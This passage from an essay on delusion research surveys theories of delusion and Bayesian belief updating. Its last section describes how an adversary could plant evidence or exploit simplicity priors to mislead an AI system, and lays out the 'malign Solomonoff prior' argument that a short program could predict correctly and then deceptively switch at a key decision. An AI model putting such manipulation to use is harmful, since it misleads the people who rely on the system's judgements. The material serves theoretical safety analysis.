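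Healthy people can also come to believe very strange things if the people around them do. Whole communities have believed that a prowler was gassing residents, or that foreign airships were invading at a time when nobody could have built them. Unlike most conspiracy beliefs, these scares involve a personal danger to the believer. They may affect thousands of people but usually end within weeks. Sometimes one patient's delusion spreads to relatives. A man with amphetamine psychosis believed that his walls contained listening devices and that he could tell by looking at the bricks which ones held them. His parents came to believe this too, although they had none of the usual risk factors for psychosis.

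One-factor theorists could cite these cases alongside people who believe aliens abducted them, but Bell and colleagues conclude that if ordinary social life can produce beliefs as irrational as delusions, irrationality can't be what sets delusions apart. They think the difference is that healthy people take such beliefs from their group and drop them when the group loses interest, whereas patients form theirs alone and keep them even when others shun them for it.

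This partly justifies the exemption for culturally accepted beliefs, which Sullivan-Bissett questions. In *Religion and delusion*, McKay and Ross also defend the exemption because they think it is useful to clinicians and fits the growing recognition that people form beliefs partly for social reasons. But even if social influence can produce strange beliefs in healthy people, it doesn't follow that a social fault produces them in patients.

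### Why delusions are mostly about people

The themes of delusions are more direct evidence for a social fault. *Delusional Themes are More Varied Than Previously Assumed*, a meta-analysis of 155 studies from 37 countries, found that about 57% of patients with psychosis had persecutory or paranoid delusions. Delusional jealousy and erotomania also concern other people by definition, and patients with grandiose delusions often believe they have risen in rank or have a mission to the world. According to *Differential Impact of Social and Non-social Cues on Decision-making*, persecution is a common theme whether the cause is schizophrenia, Parkinson's disease or drugs, and it varies remarkably little between cultures. A missing response to faces may explain why a patient thinks of an impostor, but it can't explain why delusions are so often about people.

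Bell and colleagues propose that delusions involve a fault in what they call coalitional cognition, the abilities people use to form alliances, judge status and work out who is on whose side. A person with this fault would misread social situations, which would explain the themes of delusions, and would be less influenced by other people's opinions, which would explain why delusions last. For example, a man might wrongly sense a romantic connection with a high-status person such as Madonna, decide that she is in love with him, and be unable to correct the idea by talking it over.

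The social themes of delusions are weaker evidence than they seem, because healthy people also spend much of their time thinking about other people, and delusions might simply reflect that. Bell and colleagues also admit that some delusions don't fit, such as the belief that parasites have infested one's body. Standard tests of social cognition barely predict who has delusions. Bell and colleagues reply that these tests mostly measure how someone responds to brief, static information about individuals, not how they deal with groups. They may be right, but then the proposed fault is largely untested.

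Proponents of this view also point to dopamine. Long-term use of stimulants, which increase dopamine activity, can cause delusions, and the same drugs make healthy people more sociable. Antipsychotic drugs block dopamine receptors and reduce both delusions and social engagement. However, other theories of delusion also give dopamine a role, so this evidence does little to favour the social theory over them.

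### Checking the claim and checking the speaker

If other people normally keep our beliefs in check, we need a way to decide which of them to trust. Connors and Halligan (2015), in *A cognitive account of belief*, note that people who learn from others can find out about dangers without facing them. But they may also learn false things. Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010), in *Epistemic Vigilance*, argue that people therefore have "epistemic vigilance", a set of mental mechanisms for guarding against misinformation.

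Honest mistakes alone might not require much vigilance. Other people are wrong no more often than we are, and they know things we don't, so we could benefit from trusting their competence blindly. Their differing interests are a greater problem, because a speaker who wants to produce some effect in a listener will do best to say whatever produces it, true or false.

One kind of vigilance is checking the speaker, who must be both competent and honest to be worth believing. A speaker's trustworthiness can depend on the occasion. In an example from Sperber and colleagues, Joan is a good guide to Japanese prints, but less so when she is selling one. Three-year-olds already prefer informants who mean well and have been accurate before, and four-year-olds can predict that a dishonest informant will say something false.

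In the other kind, the listener compares the claim itself with what they already believe. Suppose you think Gil is a doctor, and Lucy tells you he is 22. You know how long medical training takes, so you have to doubt either Lucy or your belief about Gil. Nobody could check a claim against everything they know, which was Fodor's worry about judging plausibility in general. Sperber and colleagues partly answer this worry by pointing out that a listener has to bring some relevant knowledge to mind to understand a remark at all, and can then use that knowledge to check it. This takes little effort, but it will miss any conflict with knowledge the listener didn't bring to mind.

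People may also examine a claim more carefully when they are suspicious of the speaker. *Beware of vested interests* describes an experiment in which participants judged whether conclusions followed from a survey of a fictitious town. They were better at spotting unjustified conclusions when these came from a corrupt politician than when they came from a respected member of the community.

In Bayesian terms, checking the claim means consulting its prior probability, while checking the speaker means estimating a likelihood ratio, which is how much more likely the speaker is to say it if it is true than if it is false. If the speaker would say it either way, the ratio is 1 and the statement is not evidence for the claim.

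Of the mechanisms that might screen out implausible hypotheses, only vigilance towards the speaker specifically addresses deception. A low prior, a short list of candidates and a detector for bizarreness all depend on the hypothesis's content, so someone promoting a false explanation can choose one plausible enough to get past them. A listener who asks why this person wants to be believed might still notice the deception. An AI system would need to ask this too, whether or not current language models do.

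### Are patients too vigilant?

McKay and Hugo Mercier, one of Sperber's co-authors, later applied this idea to delusions in *Delusions as epistemic hypervigilance* (2023). They argue that people gain little by questioning their own senses but a good deal by questioning what others tell them, and that a person with a delusion takes this imbalance too far. He trusts his own odd experience and distrusts everyone who contradicts it, so he adopts the belief on little evidence and keeps it despite a great deal of evidence against it.

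A general distrust of other people seems unlikely, though. In *Belief Revision and Delusions*, Kaliuzhna, Chambon and colleagues (2012) asked 30 patients with schizophrenia, nearly all of whom had delusions, and 30 healthy people to guess the dates of 35 events, such as the death of Marilyn Monroe. Participants then saw another person's guess and could change their own. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the advice and 1 means adopting it completely, healthy people averaged 0.39 and patients 0.54. Patients with more severe delusions tended to take more advice.

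Both groups had little confidence in their first guesses, and nobody had an obvious reason to mislead them about Marilyn Monroe. Motives may matter more in the experiment in *Trusting and learning from others*, where participants had to choose between lakes, one of which was better. More paranoid participants were less likely to follow another player's advice but no less likely to copy a choice they had observed. We would expect this if paranoia makes people suspicious of motives, since advice can be intended to mislead. The result was only just statistically significant.

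Patients can even rely on social information more than on other evidence. *Models of Dynamic Belief Updating in Psychosis* describes a task that combined a deck of cards with a face looking in one direction or another. Patients with schizophrenia gave more weight to the gaze than to the cards. *Probing the Hypersalience Hypothesis* warns against concluding from advice-taking experiments that people prone to psychosis change their minds more readily in general, because other tasks suggest the opposite.

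Bell and colleagues predict that patients will have trouble communicating their beliefs in group decisions mainly when the topic relates to the delusion. This prediction is compatible with the advice experiments, but their theory then has the same difficulty as reasoning theories in explaining why a general ability should fail on only one subject.

### How hard are people to fool?

Mercier thinks healthy people are also rather difficult to persuade. In *How Good Are We At Evaluating Communicated Information?* (2021) and elsewhere, he argues that a species that believed whatever it heard would have been misled too often for communication to remain worthwhile. He notes that leaflets and automated calls have almost no net effect on presidential elections. He thinks people usually accept a false idea because it already seems intuitive to them, and that they may profess stranger ideas for social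 reasons, without believing them in a way that affects what they do.

Some of the older evidence for gullibility has also turned out to be weak. Daniel Gilbert and colleagues showed participants statements about the meanings of supposed Hopi words and told them whether each one was true or false. Participants who were distracted at that moment tended to remember false statements as true, which seemed to support the Spinozan view of belief. But Sperber and colleagues note that it made no difference to the participants whether these statements were false. Later researchers used statements whose falsity would matter, such as "Patrick is a good father", and did not find automatic acceptance.

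Traditions of Conflict's *Book Review* of Mercier's book on the subject agrees that scholars have exaggerated how gullible people are, but doubts that vigilance makes deception rare or unsuccessful. Sperber and colleagues themselves report that people are bad at telling from behaviour whether someone is lying. Even trained people find it hard, and children as young as three can lie without being caught.

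The cases that Bell and colleagues collected are a more serious problem for Mercier. Members of one religious group killed themselves because they expected to join a spaceship accompanying the Hale-Bopp comet, so they were not just professing the belief. But members of such groups typically have intense contact with each other and few ties to outsiders, and isolation also makes people more likely to take on a relative's delusion. People may be hard to fool only while they can still hear from someone who disagrees.

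Sperber (2013) argues in *Speakers are honest because hearers are vigilant* that most speakers tell the truth largely because their listeners are on guard. If so, each of us benefits from other people's vigilance as well as our own. Someone dealing alone with a speaker who has no reputation to lose would have much less protection.

Other people also help by arguing with us. Sperber and colleagues think people reason mainly to persuade others and to judge others' arguments, so they tend to look for reasons that support their own side. This works quite well in a group that disagrees but wants the right answer, because each side looks for the flaws in the other's case. When everyone already agrees, opinions tend to become more extreme, which is one worry about delusions that grow in conversation with chatbots. Courts and scientific journals organise disagreement, and *Institutions of epistemic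 vigilance* treats the newspaper press as another institution meant to check claims before people rely on them.

### Six sources that may be one

Sperber and colleagues point out that the number of people who accept an idea counts as evidence for it only if they came to it independently. They suggest that people may notice a lack of independence in face-to-face conversation but overlook it when a claim has spread through a whole population.

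Suppose a claim has prior odds of one in a million, and six sources repeat it. Each source would certainly repeat it if it were true and has a one in ten chance of repeating it if it is false, so each report has a likelihood ratio of 10. If the sources are independent, their ratios multiply to a million, and the odds become even.

But suppose there is a one in a thousand chance that, if the claim is false, a single party would plant it with all six sources. The probability of hearing the false claim from all of them is then

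0.001 × 1 + 0.999 × 0.1⁶ ≈ 0.001

The probability of hearing the claim from all six if it is true is at most 1, so the joint likelihood ratio cannot exceed about 1,000. The odds that the claim is true therefore stay near one in a thousand. Someone planting the claim is unlikely, but still far more likely than the claim being true.

Adding more sources doesn't help much if the same party could have planted those too:

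| Number of sources | Final odds if they are independent | Joint likelihood ratio if one party may have planted them all | Final odds in that case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 100,000 | 9.9 | 1 to 101,000 |
| 3 | 1 to 1,000 | 500 | 1 to 2,000 |
| 6 | 1 to 1 | 999 | 1 to 1,001 |
| 12 | 1,000,000 to 1 | 1,000 | 1 to 1,000 |

After six sources, another six barely change the odds. But three equally good sources that the party could not have reached would bring the odds to about even. Someone checking the claim should therefore look for evidence outside the party's control instead of counting the sources that repeat it.

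The limit also applies to true claims, and it is tighter for more suspicious people. For example, a man might be 99% sure that his wife is a stranger, and think there is an even chance that an impostor would have persuaded all his friends and relatives to vouch for her. Their testimony can then at most double the odds that she is his wife, so he would still be about 98% sure that she is a stranger, however many of them he asked.

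## What experiments show about how people with delusions use evidence

A man who discounts his friends' testimony because an impostor might have persuaded them to lie is reasoning sensibly from a strange premise. Another man might fail to take in the same testimony, yet sound much the same in conversation. Psychologists have tried to tell these possibilities apart by giving people with delusions problems about beads, fish and other subjects unrelated to their delusions.

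### The beads task

In *Probabilistic judgements in deluded and non-deluded subjects*, Huq, Garety and Hemsley (1988) used two jars of beads, one with 85 beads of one colour and 15 of another, and the other with the reverse. The experimenter drew beads one at a time from a hidden jar, and participants could ask for as many as they liked before saying which jar it was. Nearly half of the 15 deluded participants decided after a single bead. As a group, they asked for fewer beads than healthy people or other psychiatric patients did and were more certain of their answers, a pattern psychologists call jumping to conclusions.

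Later studies mostly found the same difference. Dudley, Taylor and colleagues (2016), in *Psychosis, Delusions and the "Jumping to Conclusions" Reasoning Bias*, combined 33 studies and found that people with psychosis decided about 1.4 beads sooner than healthy people. In 22 studies that counted very early decisions, 48% of people with psychosis and 29% of healthy people stopped after one or two beads. But patients who currently had delusions decided only 0.6 of a bead sooner than patients who did not. Dudley and colleagues conclude that jumping to conclusions is neither necessary nor sufficient for a delusion, since many healthy people do it and about half of patients don't.

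If jumping to conclusions caused delusions, we might expect hastier people to have more delusional ideas, but this relationship is weak at best. *Jumping to conclusions about the beads task?* (Ross, McKay and colleagues, 2015) found a correlation of only −0.10 between delusional ideas and the number of beads requested, across 2,237 people. *Jumping to Conclusions Style along the Continuum of Delusions* (So and Kwok, 2015) found that 28 patients with delusions were hasty but that healthy people prone to delusional ideas were not. The largest analysis, *Jumping to conclusions and delusional ideation* (2025), found no meaningful relationship across 42 studies and 7,604 people, although people with current delusions were again hastier than the general population.

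Some patients may misunderstand the task, but if confusion explained the difference between patients and healthy people, the difference should shrink when participants have practice or several trials. In the studies that Dudley and colleagues combined, it was larger. Testing conditions are harder to rule out as an explanation. A patient who wants to get back to the ward might stop early for that reason alone, and *The Effect of Situational Experiment Conditions on Hasty Decision Making* notes that only three of the 35 studies in an earlier meta-analysis clearly reported their testing conditions.

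Most of the studies were also small. *Problems in measuring the JTC-bias in patients with psychotic disorders* describes a much larger one, which tested 300 patients and used fish instead of beads. In that study, 53% of patients and 41% of controls decided hastily, which was not a significant difference. It also found no link between hasty decisions and how convinced the patients were. But it had only 51 controls, so it could easily have missed a real difference of 12 percentage points.

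Even a perfectly reliable result from the beads task would not show whether patients neglect prior plausibility. Both jars are equally likely at the start, so the posterior odds equal the likelihood ratio. The probability of the matching jar is 0.85 after one bead and 0.97 after two of the same colour, and someone who ignored priors would get the same answers. McKay's bias towards explanatory adequacy makes priors more equal, but these are already equal, so the bias has no effect at any strength. Someone who stops after one bead may have estimated the probability correctly and be content with an 85% chance of being right.

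### Changing an interpretation

Todd Woodward and colleagues developed a task that comes closer to what a patient has to do when other people argue with him. In an example from *The hyper-systemizing hypothesis*, participants first read that Jenny can't fall asleep and rate how plausible four interpretations are. Two are lures, which seem likely at first: Jenny is nervous about an exam, or worried about her ill mother. The true interpretation, that she is excited about Christmas morning, seems less likely at first, and the fourth is absurd throughout. Participants then read two more statements, such as that Jenny can't wait until it is finally morning, and rate the interpretations again after each one.

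People have a bias against disconfirming evidence if they lower their ratings of the lures too little, and a bias against confirming evidence if they raise their rating of the true interpretation too little. Researchers also measure liberal acceptance, the tendency to find interpretations plausible when most people would dismiss them.

*Association of the jumping to conclusions and evidence integration biases with delusions* (McLean, Mattiske and Balzan, 2017) combined studies of all these biases. The table shows its results as given in *Positive symptoms* (2022), a summary by the Australian research institute NeuRA. Each number is the difference between two group averages, in standard deviations.

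| Bias | Schizophrenia with delusions compared with healthy people | Schizophrenia without current delusions compared with healthy people | Schizophrenia with delusions compared with schizophrenia without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jumping to conclusions | 0.71 | 0.12 (not significant) | 0.33 |
| Against disconfirming evidence | 0.56 | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| Against confirming evidence | 0.53 | 0.22 (not significant) | 0.39 |
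| Liberal acceptance | 0.79 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

All four biases are stronger in patients who currently have delusions than in patients without them, so they are not just an effect of having schizophrenia. But the groups overlap a great deal. Across eight studies with 466 people, the difference in bias against disconfirming evidence was 0.31 standard deviations, though the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 0.02 to 0.60. If scores follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.31 means that about 62% of patients with delusions are more biased in this way than the average patient without them.

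The result is consistent with Coltheart and Davies's view that patients fail at the seventh of their eight steps, but it is hard to reconcile with McKay's proposal. If patients gave too much weight to fit, as McKay proposes, they should drop the lures faster than other people do, because the lures fit the later statements badly.

The best objection is to the name of the bias. In *Fast and slow thinking in distressing delusions*, Ward and Garety point to factor analyses, which look for scores that rise and fall together. These analyses suggest that patients have trouble taking in evidence of either kind. The two biases in the second and third rows of the table are about equally large, which supports this. A patient who is slow to accept that Jenny is excited about Christmas seems to be making too little use of new information in general, since he isn't defending a cherished belief.

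Zhao, Deng and Cannon (2024), in *Impaired belief revision yet intact information seeking in positive schizotypy*, showed participants pictures of social situations that became clearer in stages, and let them skip the later stages. People with more traits resembling mild psychotic symptoms were worse at revising their interpretations but sought as much information as others, which suggests that they didn't fail to revise because they looked at less evidence. These people were not patients, though, and someone with a real delusion may have stronger reasons to avoid evidence.

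Researchers find larger effects when they measure inflexibility about the delusion itself. *Reasoning and interpretation cognitive biases related to psychotic characteristics* reports a medium to large association between inflexible belief and delusional conviction, but notes that some measures overlap with the symptoms they are supposed to explain. For example, asking patients whether they could be mistaken about their delusion partly measures how convinced they are.

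### Varying the prior and the evidence separately

Testing whether patients neglect priors requires cases where the prior and the evidence favor different hypotheses. The fisher task, which Renaud Jardri and colleagues published in 2017, can provide such cases. A fisherman has caught a red fish, and participants say how confident they are about which of two lakes it came from. They know how much he prefers each lake (the prior) and what proportion of the fish in each lake are red (the likelihood).

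Suppose he goes to the left lake four times as often as the right one, but only 30% of the fish in the left lake are red, compared with 70% in the right. These numbers are invented.

| How the participant reasons | Probability that the fish came from the left lake |
|---|---|
| Follows Bayes' theorem | 0.63 |
| Ignores the prior | 0.30 |
| Counts the evidence twice | 0.42 |
| Counts the prior twice | 0.87 |
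| Has McKay's bias, with x = 0.02 | 0.62 |

Jardri and colleagues found that patients with schizophrenia and healthy people both departed from Bayes' theorem. A model of circular inference, in which people count some information more than once, described both groups better. Patients overcounted the evidence more than healthy people did, and the patients who overcounted it most had more severe positive symptoms, which include delusions and hallucinations. Overcounting the prior was associated with negative symptoms, such as lack of motivation.

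This is the most direct laboratory evidence that patients give evidence too much weight relative to the prior. But a model that can overcount in two directions will fit more patterns of answers than Bayes' theorem can, so a better fit does not prove that signals circulate in the brain. In *A Review on Neural Network Models of Schizophrenia and Autism Spectrum Disorder*, Lanillos, Oliva and colleagues (2019) make the related complaint that people who model these conditions tend to build an explanation around one simplified effect, often because of the kind of network they use.

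The last row of the table also shows that a bias of 0.02, which was enough to produce the Capgras delusion in McKay's calculation, changes the answer here by only about one percentage point. No experiment of ordinary size would detect that. The bias has a large effect only when the prior is very low. Suppose the fisherman went to the left lake once in a thousand trips and red fish were 100 times as common there. An unbiased participant would give the left lake a probability of 0.09, while a participant with a bias of 0.02 would give it 0.53. A task like this would test McKay's proposal much better than one with moderate priors, provided participants believed the prior they were given.

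### Expected and unexpected outcomes

Other experiments test how people respond to surprises. In a 2007 imaging study, Corlett and colleagues scanned 12 people with delusions and 12 healthy people while they learned which foods gave an imaginary patient an allergic reaction. Some later outcomes broke the pattern they had learned. In healthy people, part of the right frontal cortex responded more to unexpected outcomes than to expected ones. The group with delusions did not show this difference, and people whose signal was more disrupted tended to be more prone to delusional ideas.

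The result favours the prediction-error theory, but the sample was small and a scan cannot show whether the abnormal signal caused the delusions. It is also unclear why responses to expected and unexpected outcomes did not differ. The brain may respond too strongly to expected outcomes, making ordinary events seem to need explaining, which could help a delusion form. Alternatively, it may respond too weakly to unexpected outcomes, so that contrary evidence has no effect on the person's beliefs, which could help a delusion last.

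In *Neural correlates of uncertainty processing in psychosis spectrum disorder* (2025), 19 patients and 40 healthy people predicted a noisy outcome in a setting that sometimes changed suddenly. The patients tended to keep their beliefs after large prediction errors, when they most needed to change them, though they did not update more slowly overall. Participants who did worse on the task reported more delusional ideas, even after the researchers controlled for general cognitive ability.

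A randomised trial seems at first to point the other way. *Prior Expectations of Volatility Following Psychotherapy for Delusions* (2025) studied 62 people with severe and lasting persecutory delusions. After psychotherapy, they had a weaker expectation that their surroundings would keep changing, and related activity fell in the caudate nucleus, a region deep in the brain. A person who expects constant change ought to revise beliefs too readily, but may instead treat a surprise as another change in the world and so never conclude that the original belief was wrong. The expectation could also have weakened because people felt less threatened, in which case it need not have been maintaining the delusion.

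Li and Li (2023), in *Schizophrenia research under the framework of predictive coding*, report the same conflict in the wider literature: some studies link proneness to delusions with stronger priors and others with weaker ones. Researchers usually reconcile these findings by supposing that the balance between priors and incoming evidence differs across levels of the brain's hierarchy, which is also how Corlett and colleagues reconcile delusions with hallucinations.

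*Relating latent factors of reasoning, affect, and cognition to the delusional experience* (2026) looked for groups of measures that go together. One group, called belief updating, included poor use of evidence in Woodward's task and excessive switching between answers in a task on jumping to conclusions. This was the only group related to how firmly people held their delusions, and it was not related to how many delusional ideas they had. Difficulty with updating may therefore have more to do with keeping a delusion than with having odd ideas. But the study could not show whether the difficulty with updating or the firmly held delusion comes first, and its combined measure includes both changing one's mind too little and changing it too often.

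### Can a person with a delusion respond to evidence?

All these differences are matters of degree. Flores (2021), in *Delusional Evidence-Responsiveness*, argues that people with delusions still have the capacity to respond rationally to evidence against their delusions, but that other things usually stop them from using it. Similarly, someone may be able to run ten kilometres in under 40 minutes but do it only when rested, uninjured and motivated.

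Flores thinks three things mask patients' capacity to respond to evidence. Strange experiences keep supplying apparent evidence for the delusion. Patients may have motives for keeping the belief, since giving it up means admitting that something has gone badly wrong with their mind. And reasoning biases take effort to overcome. The strange experiences can persist even after the delusion has gone. A man called HS, who had recovered from the delusion that he could still move his paralysed limbs, knew that he could not walk but still felt as if he could and had to tell himself otherwise.

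Patients' responses to contrary evidence suggest that they often understand it. JK, who believed she was dead, agreed that her doctors would not feel their hearts beating if they were dead. She could feel her own heart, and concluded that her case must be an exception. The writer Esmé Weijun Wang, who believed for a time that she was dead, describes avoiding evidence that she was alive. Flores points out that people have little reason to avoid evidence that could not change their minds.

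Some patients change their minds. One patient with the Capgras delusion had taken a woman called Mary for someone else. The patient eventually noticed that the woman knew about things that had happened 40 years earlier, wondered how she had learned them, and worked out that she might have been Mary all along. Cognitive behavioural therapy, in which a therapist helps the patient test beliefs against evidence, also reduces delusional conviction, though the effects are mostly small to medium. Therapy involves much besides evidence, such as regular contact with someone who listens, so its success supports Flores less strongly than the case histories do.

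Flores attributes the bias against disconfirming evidence to liberal acceptance, the tendency to find far-fetched explanations plausible. Everyone looks for ways to reconcile awkward facts with a firm belief, and people with this tendency will find more. This is a good suggestion, but it can't explain the whole pattern, because McLean and colleagues found that patients with delusions also underuse evidence for the true interpretation, whereas Flores says that people with the bias use supporting evidence as well as anyone else.

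Flores's argument is strong against the idea that patients have lost the ability to revise beliefs. It is much weaker against the view of Coltheart's group that belief evaluation is weakened but still partly works. Flores counts reasoning biases among the things that mask the ability, so a two-factor theorist could accept nearly all the evidence and call one of those biases the second factor.

### How a rational reasoner can protect a belief

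A person may even keep a false belief without making any mistake in reasoning. *How to never be wrong* (Gershman, 2018) begins with Uranus, whose orbit did not match what Newton's theory of gravity predicted. In 1845 two astronomers calculated that an unseen planet could be responsible, and observers found Neptune the following year. One of the two astronomers, Le Verrier, later proposed another unseen planet, Vulcan, to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit, but Vulcan turned out not to exist. In each case he kept the central hypothesis, Newton's theory, and changed an auxiliary hypothesis, one of the assumptions that connect a theory with observations.

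Let h be the central hypothesis, a the auxiliary hypothesis, and d an observation that rules out only the combination of the two. Gershman takes the following formula from the philosopher Michael Strevens:

P(h | d) = P(h) × (1 − P(a | h)) / (1 − P(a | h) × P(h))

Suppose a man with the Capgras delusion believes that the woman in his house is a stranger, and assumes that a stranger would not have studied his wife's past. If the woman then describes his honeymoon in detail, he must give up either the belief or the assumption.

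| Probability that she is a stranger, before | Probability that a stranger would not have studied his wife | Probability that she is a stranger, after |
|---|---|---|
| 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.09 |
| 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.91 |

He gives up the delusion in the first row but largely keeps it in the third, because he already thought an impostor might well have prepared. If he still believes she is a stranger, he must now also believe she has studied his wife, so describing their wedding too will make no difference. This may be one reason why relatives who repeat the same kind of argument fail to persuade. Gershman suggests that to change someone's mind, we have to undermine the auxiliary hypotheses one at a time.

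The table also shows how liberal acceptance could produce a bias against disconfirming evidence. If a man readily believes that an impostor would study his wife, he moves from the second row to the third, and his conviction weakens less. His arithmetic is correct, but he finds the excuse too plausible.

Healthy people seem to use auxiliary hypotheses in this way. Gershman and colleagues asked participants to choose between two mines that yielded either gold or rocks. In one condition they told participants that a bandit sometimes replaced the contents with rocks, and in another that a tycoon sometimes replaced them with gold. Participants gave less weight to outcomes that the hidden agent might have caused. For example, they learned relatively more from finding rocks when the agent was the tycoon, who left only gold.

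Gershman does not claim that people are generally rational in this way, and says that nobody has yet tested the account by measuring the hypotheses, priors and likelihoods independently. The account also explains how a firmly held belief survives, but not how a man comes to believe that his wife is a stranger. If he starts out nearly certain that she is his wife, he should protect that belief in the same way, for instance by supposing that he felt no warmth because he was tired.

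### Which accounts the results favour

| Result | Account it favours most | Other accounts it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Hasty decisions in the beads task | None | Nearly all of them |
| Too little revision in Woodward's task | Two-factor theory | Prediction-error theory, if patients treat new evidence as unreliable |
| Liberal acceptance | Parrott's view that patients treat too much as possible | Two-factor theory |
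| Overcounting of evidence in the fisher task | Circular inference | A strong bias towards explanatory adequacy |
| Abnormal response to unexpected outcomes | Prediction-error theory | Two-factor theory, if belief evaluation uses the same signal |
| Keeping beliefs after large errors | Doxastic conservatism | Prediction-error theory, two-factor theory and Gershman's account |
| Recovery after considering evidence | Flores's account | One-factor theory, and two-factor theory with a weakened evaluation process |

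One-factor theorists can also point out that many patients perform within the ordinary range. The one-factor position is weaker for schizophrenia than for other conditions, because the average differences remain when researchers compare patients with and without current delusions. One-factor theorists could reply that months of strange experiences have made the deluded patients more careless with evidence, and none of these experiments rules that out.

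Most of the patients in these studies had schizophrenia or a related disorder, whereas Coltheart's group designed the two-factor theory for people with a single delusion after brain damage. People in that second group have seldom taken the tasks, so testing them, as Corlett has offered to do, would be valuable. If they revised their views about Jenny normally, the fault would have to be specific to the delusion or to the experience behind it. If they did badly, two-factor theorists would have independent evidence of impaired belief evaluation, which lesion studies have not clearly provided.

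## How an adversary could promote a false explanation to an AI system

According to each theory of delusion, belief formation can go wrong at a particular stage, and an adversary could interfere with an AI system at the same stages. The adversary could plant evidence that fits a false hypothesis, exploit the system's judgments about which hypotheses are simple and therefore probable, or get the system to consider the false hypothesis as a candidate.

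### Planted evidence, simplicity and the list of candidates

Planting evidence works best on a system that gives too much weight to how well a hypothesis fits the evidence, as McKay thinks Capgras patients do. A system is harder to mislead if it has a realistic prior and checks whether one party could have supplied all the evidence. Researchers can study this attack by giving a system false data.

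Getting a system to consider a hypothesis matters most when it considers only a few. A system that ignored far-fetched hypotheses, as Parrott thinks healthy people do, would be safe until somebody got it to consider one. An adversary might plant evidence that no ordinary hypothesis explains well, then suggest one that does. The man whose food keeps disappearing might never think of a stranger in the attic, but he might listen to a neighbour who suggested it on the sixth morning. Therapists who suggest alien abduction to people with sleep paralysis do something similar, presumably without meaning to deceive anyone.

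Theories of delusion are less useful for understanding an adversary who exploits the prior itself, because a sensible prior counts against the impostor hypothesis. The closest human case is someone who already believed in alien visitors, and so found abduction fairly likely before the sleep paralysis began. A common suggestion is that an AI system's prior should favour simple hypotheses, but such a prior would also favour a false explanation that is simpler than the truth.

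### Solomonoff induction

The most thorough version of this preference is Solomonoff induction, a general method of prediction that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. It treats every computer program that could have produced the data so far as a hypothesis, and gives shorter programs more weight. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) gives a critical account of the method.

Suppose the data are a string of bits, x. A program explains x if its output begins with x. Its weight is 2 to the power of minus its length in bits, which is the chance of producing that program by tossing a coin for each bit. The probability of x is the sum of these weights:

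M(x) = Σ 2^(−length of p), over every program p whose output begins with x

The probability that the next bit is 1 is M(x followed by 1) divided by M(x). Suppose only two programs reproduce the string 010101. One is 10 bits long and continues with 0, and the other is 14 bits long and continues with 1. Their weights are 1/1,024 and 1/16,384, so the odds are 16 to 1 that the next bit is 0, a probability of 0.94.

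In Bayesian terms, a program's weight is its prior. Its likelihood is 1 if it has reproduced all the data and 0 if it has got any bit wrong, so the surviving programs differ only in their priors. In the beads task, by contrast, the priors are equal and only fit matters. Each extra bit of length halves a program's weight, so a program 30 bits shorter than its rival is favored by a factor of 2^30, or about a billion to one.

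If some computable process generates the data, the method's predictions almost certainly converge on the right ones. A prediction's loss is one bit if it gave the actual outcome a probability of 1/2, two bits if it gave 1/4, and so on. The method's total loss exceeds that of predicting with the true program by at most that program's length in bits.

No computer can carry out the method exactly, and no method that a computer can carry out has the same guarantee. Sterkenburg shows this with an argument from the philosopher Hilary Putnam that in effect describes an adversary. At each step, the adversary runs the predictor and supplies a bit to which the predictor gives a probability of at most 1/2. The resulting pattern follows a definite rule, but the predictor never learns it.

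The length of a program also depends on the programming language. Any general-purpose language can simulate any other, so the difference in length between any two languages is at most a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large, depending on the languages chosen. Sterkenburg also doubts that the guarantee justifies favoring simplicity. It holds because every program gets some weight, and it would still hold if longer programs got more weight than some shorter ones.

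### How a short program could contain an adversary

In 2016 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued that an adversary could manipulate Solomonoff induction because some short programs contain intelligent beings. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) sets out the argument in detail.

Xu begins with an invented programming language that is like Python, except that the programmer has to type every letter of a command ten times. Text in quotation marks is typed normally, and Python has a command that runs such text as a program. The shortest way to write almost anything in the new language is therefore to use that command to run an ordinary Python program. More generally, the shortest program for a task may do it indirectly, through something quite different, and any safety features of the language it is written in would then be useless.

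Now suppose someone uses Solomonoff induction to predict what a particular person will type next.

1. Many programs could reproduce the typing so far. One simulates the person and the room, another simulates the Earth, and another simulates the whole universe from its beginning. Running time doesn't affect a program's weight, so the whole universe may be the shortest of these, because its initial state is probably simpler to describe than the Earth's.
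2. The program that simulates the universe must also pick out this person's typing from everything else that happens, which takes a long description.
3. Another program simulates a different universe with very simple laws. If it runs for long enough, intelligent beings may evolve there.
4. These beings work out that a short program describes their universe, and that the shortest ways of reading output from it use places that are easy to specify. They take control of those places.
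5. They simulate other universes and look for someone who is about to make an important decision using Solomonoff induction. They copy that person's data into the places they control, so that their program reproduces the data perfectly.
6. They continue to predict correctly until the important decision, and then write whatever prediction will lead to the outcome they want.

Xu argues that a program that predicts correctly and then switches need not be longer than one that just predicts correctly. The program specifies only the laws, the starting state and the place to read from, and the beings themselves come up with the plan to switch.

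In the AXRP podcast interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), Vanessa Kosoy, who also works on the theory of AI alignment, explains why such a program might be shorter than the honest one. The honest program needs "bridge rules", which connect the laws of physics with what the system observes. Describing the pixels of one particular camera in terms of basic physics takes many bits. The beings can write the same data somewhere much easier to describe, such as their equivalent of electron spins.

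Xu guesses that a universe with intelligent beings takes very few bytes to specify. The rules of Conway's Game of Life, in which the cells of a grid turn on and off, might take 4 to 6 bytes in a suitable language. Xu allows 8 bytes for a starting pattern from which intelligent life would evolve and 2 for the rule that reads the output, for a total of about 16 bytes, or 128 bits. By comparison, the data leading up to an important decision might contain at least a million bytes. The figure for the starting pattern is little more than a guess, but an error of a factor of a thousand wouldn't affect the argument much.

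The beings can also concentrate on the cases that matter to them. Xu guesses that they would care about between one in a million and one in a billion universes, those where people use a programming language in which the beings' own universe has a short description. Within those universes, they might care about one decision in a thousand. Ignoring everything else would multiply their weight in the chosen cases by between a billion and a trillion, a gain of 30 to 40 bits.

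### Why giving the prior its full weight does not help

A man who gives the prior its proper weight will reject the impostor hypothesis. Giving the prior its proper weight will not lead to rejecting the malign program if that program is shorter than the honest one, because it has reproduced every observation perfectly and its shorter length gives it a higher prior.

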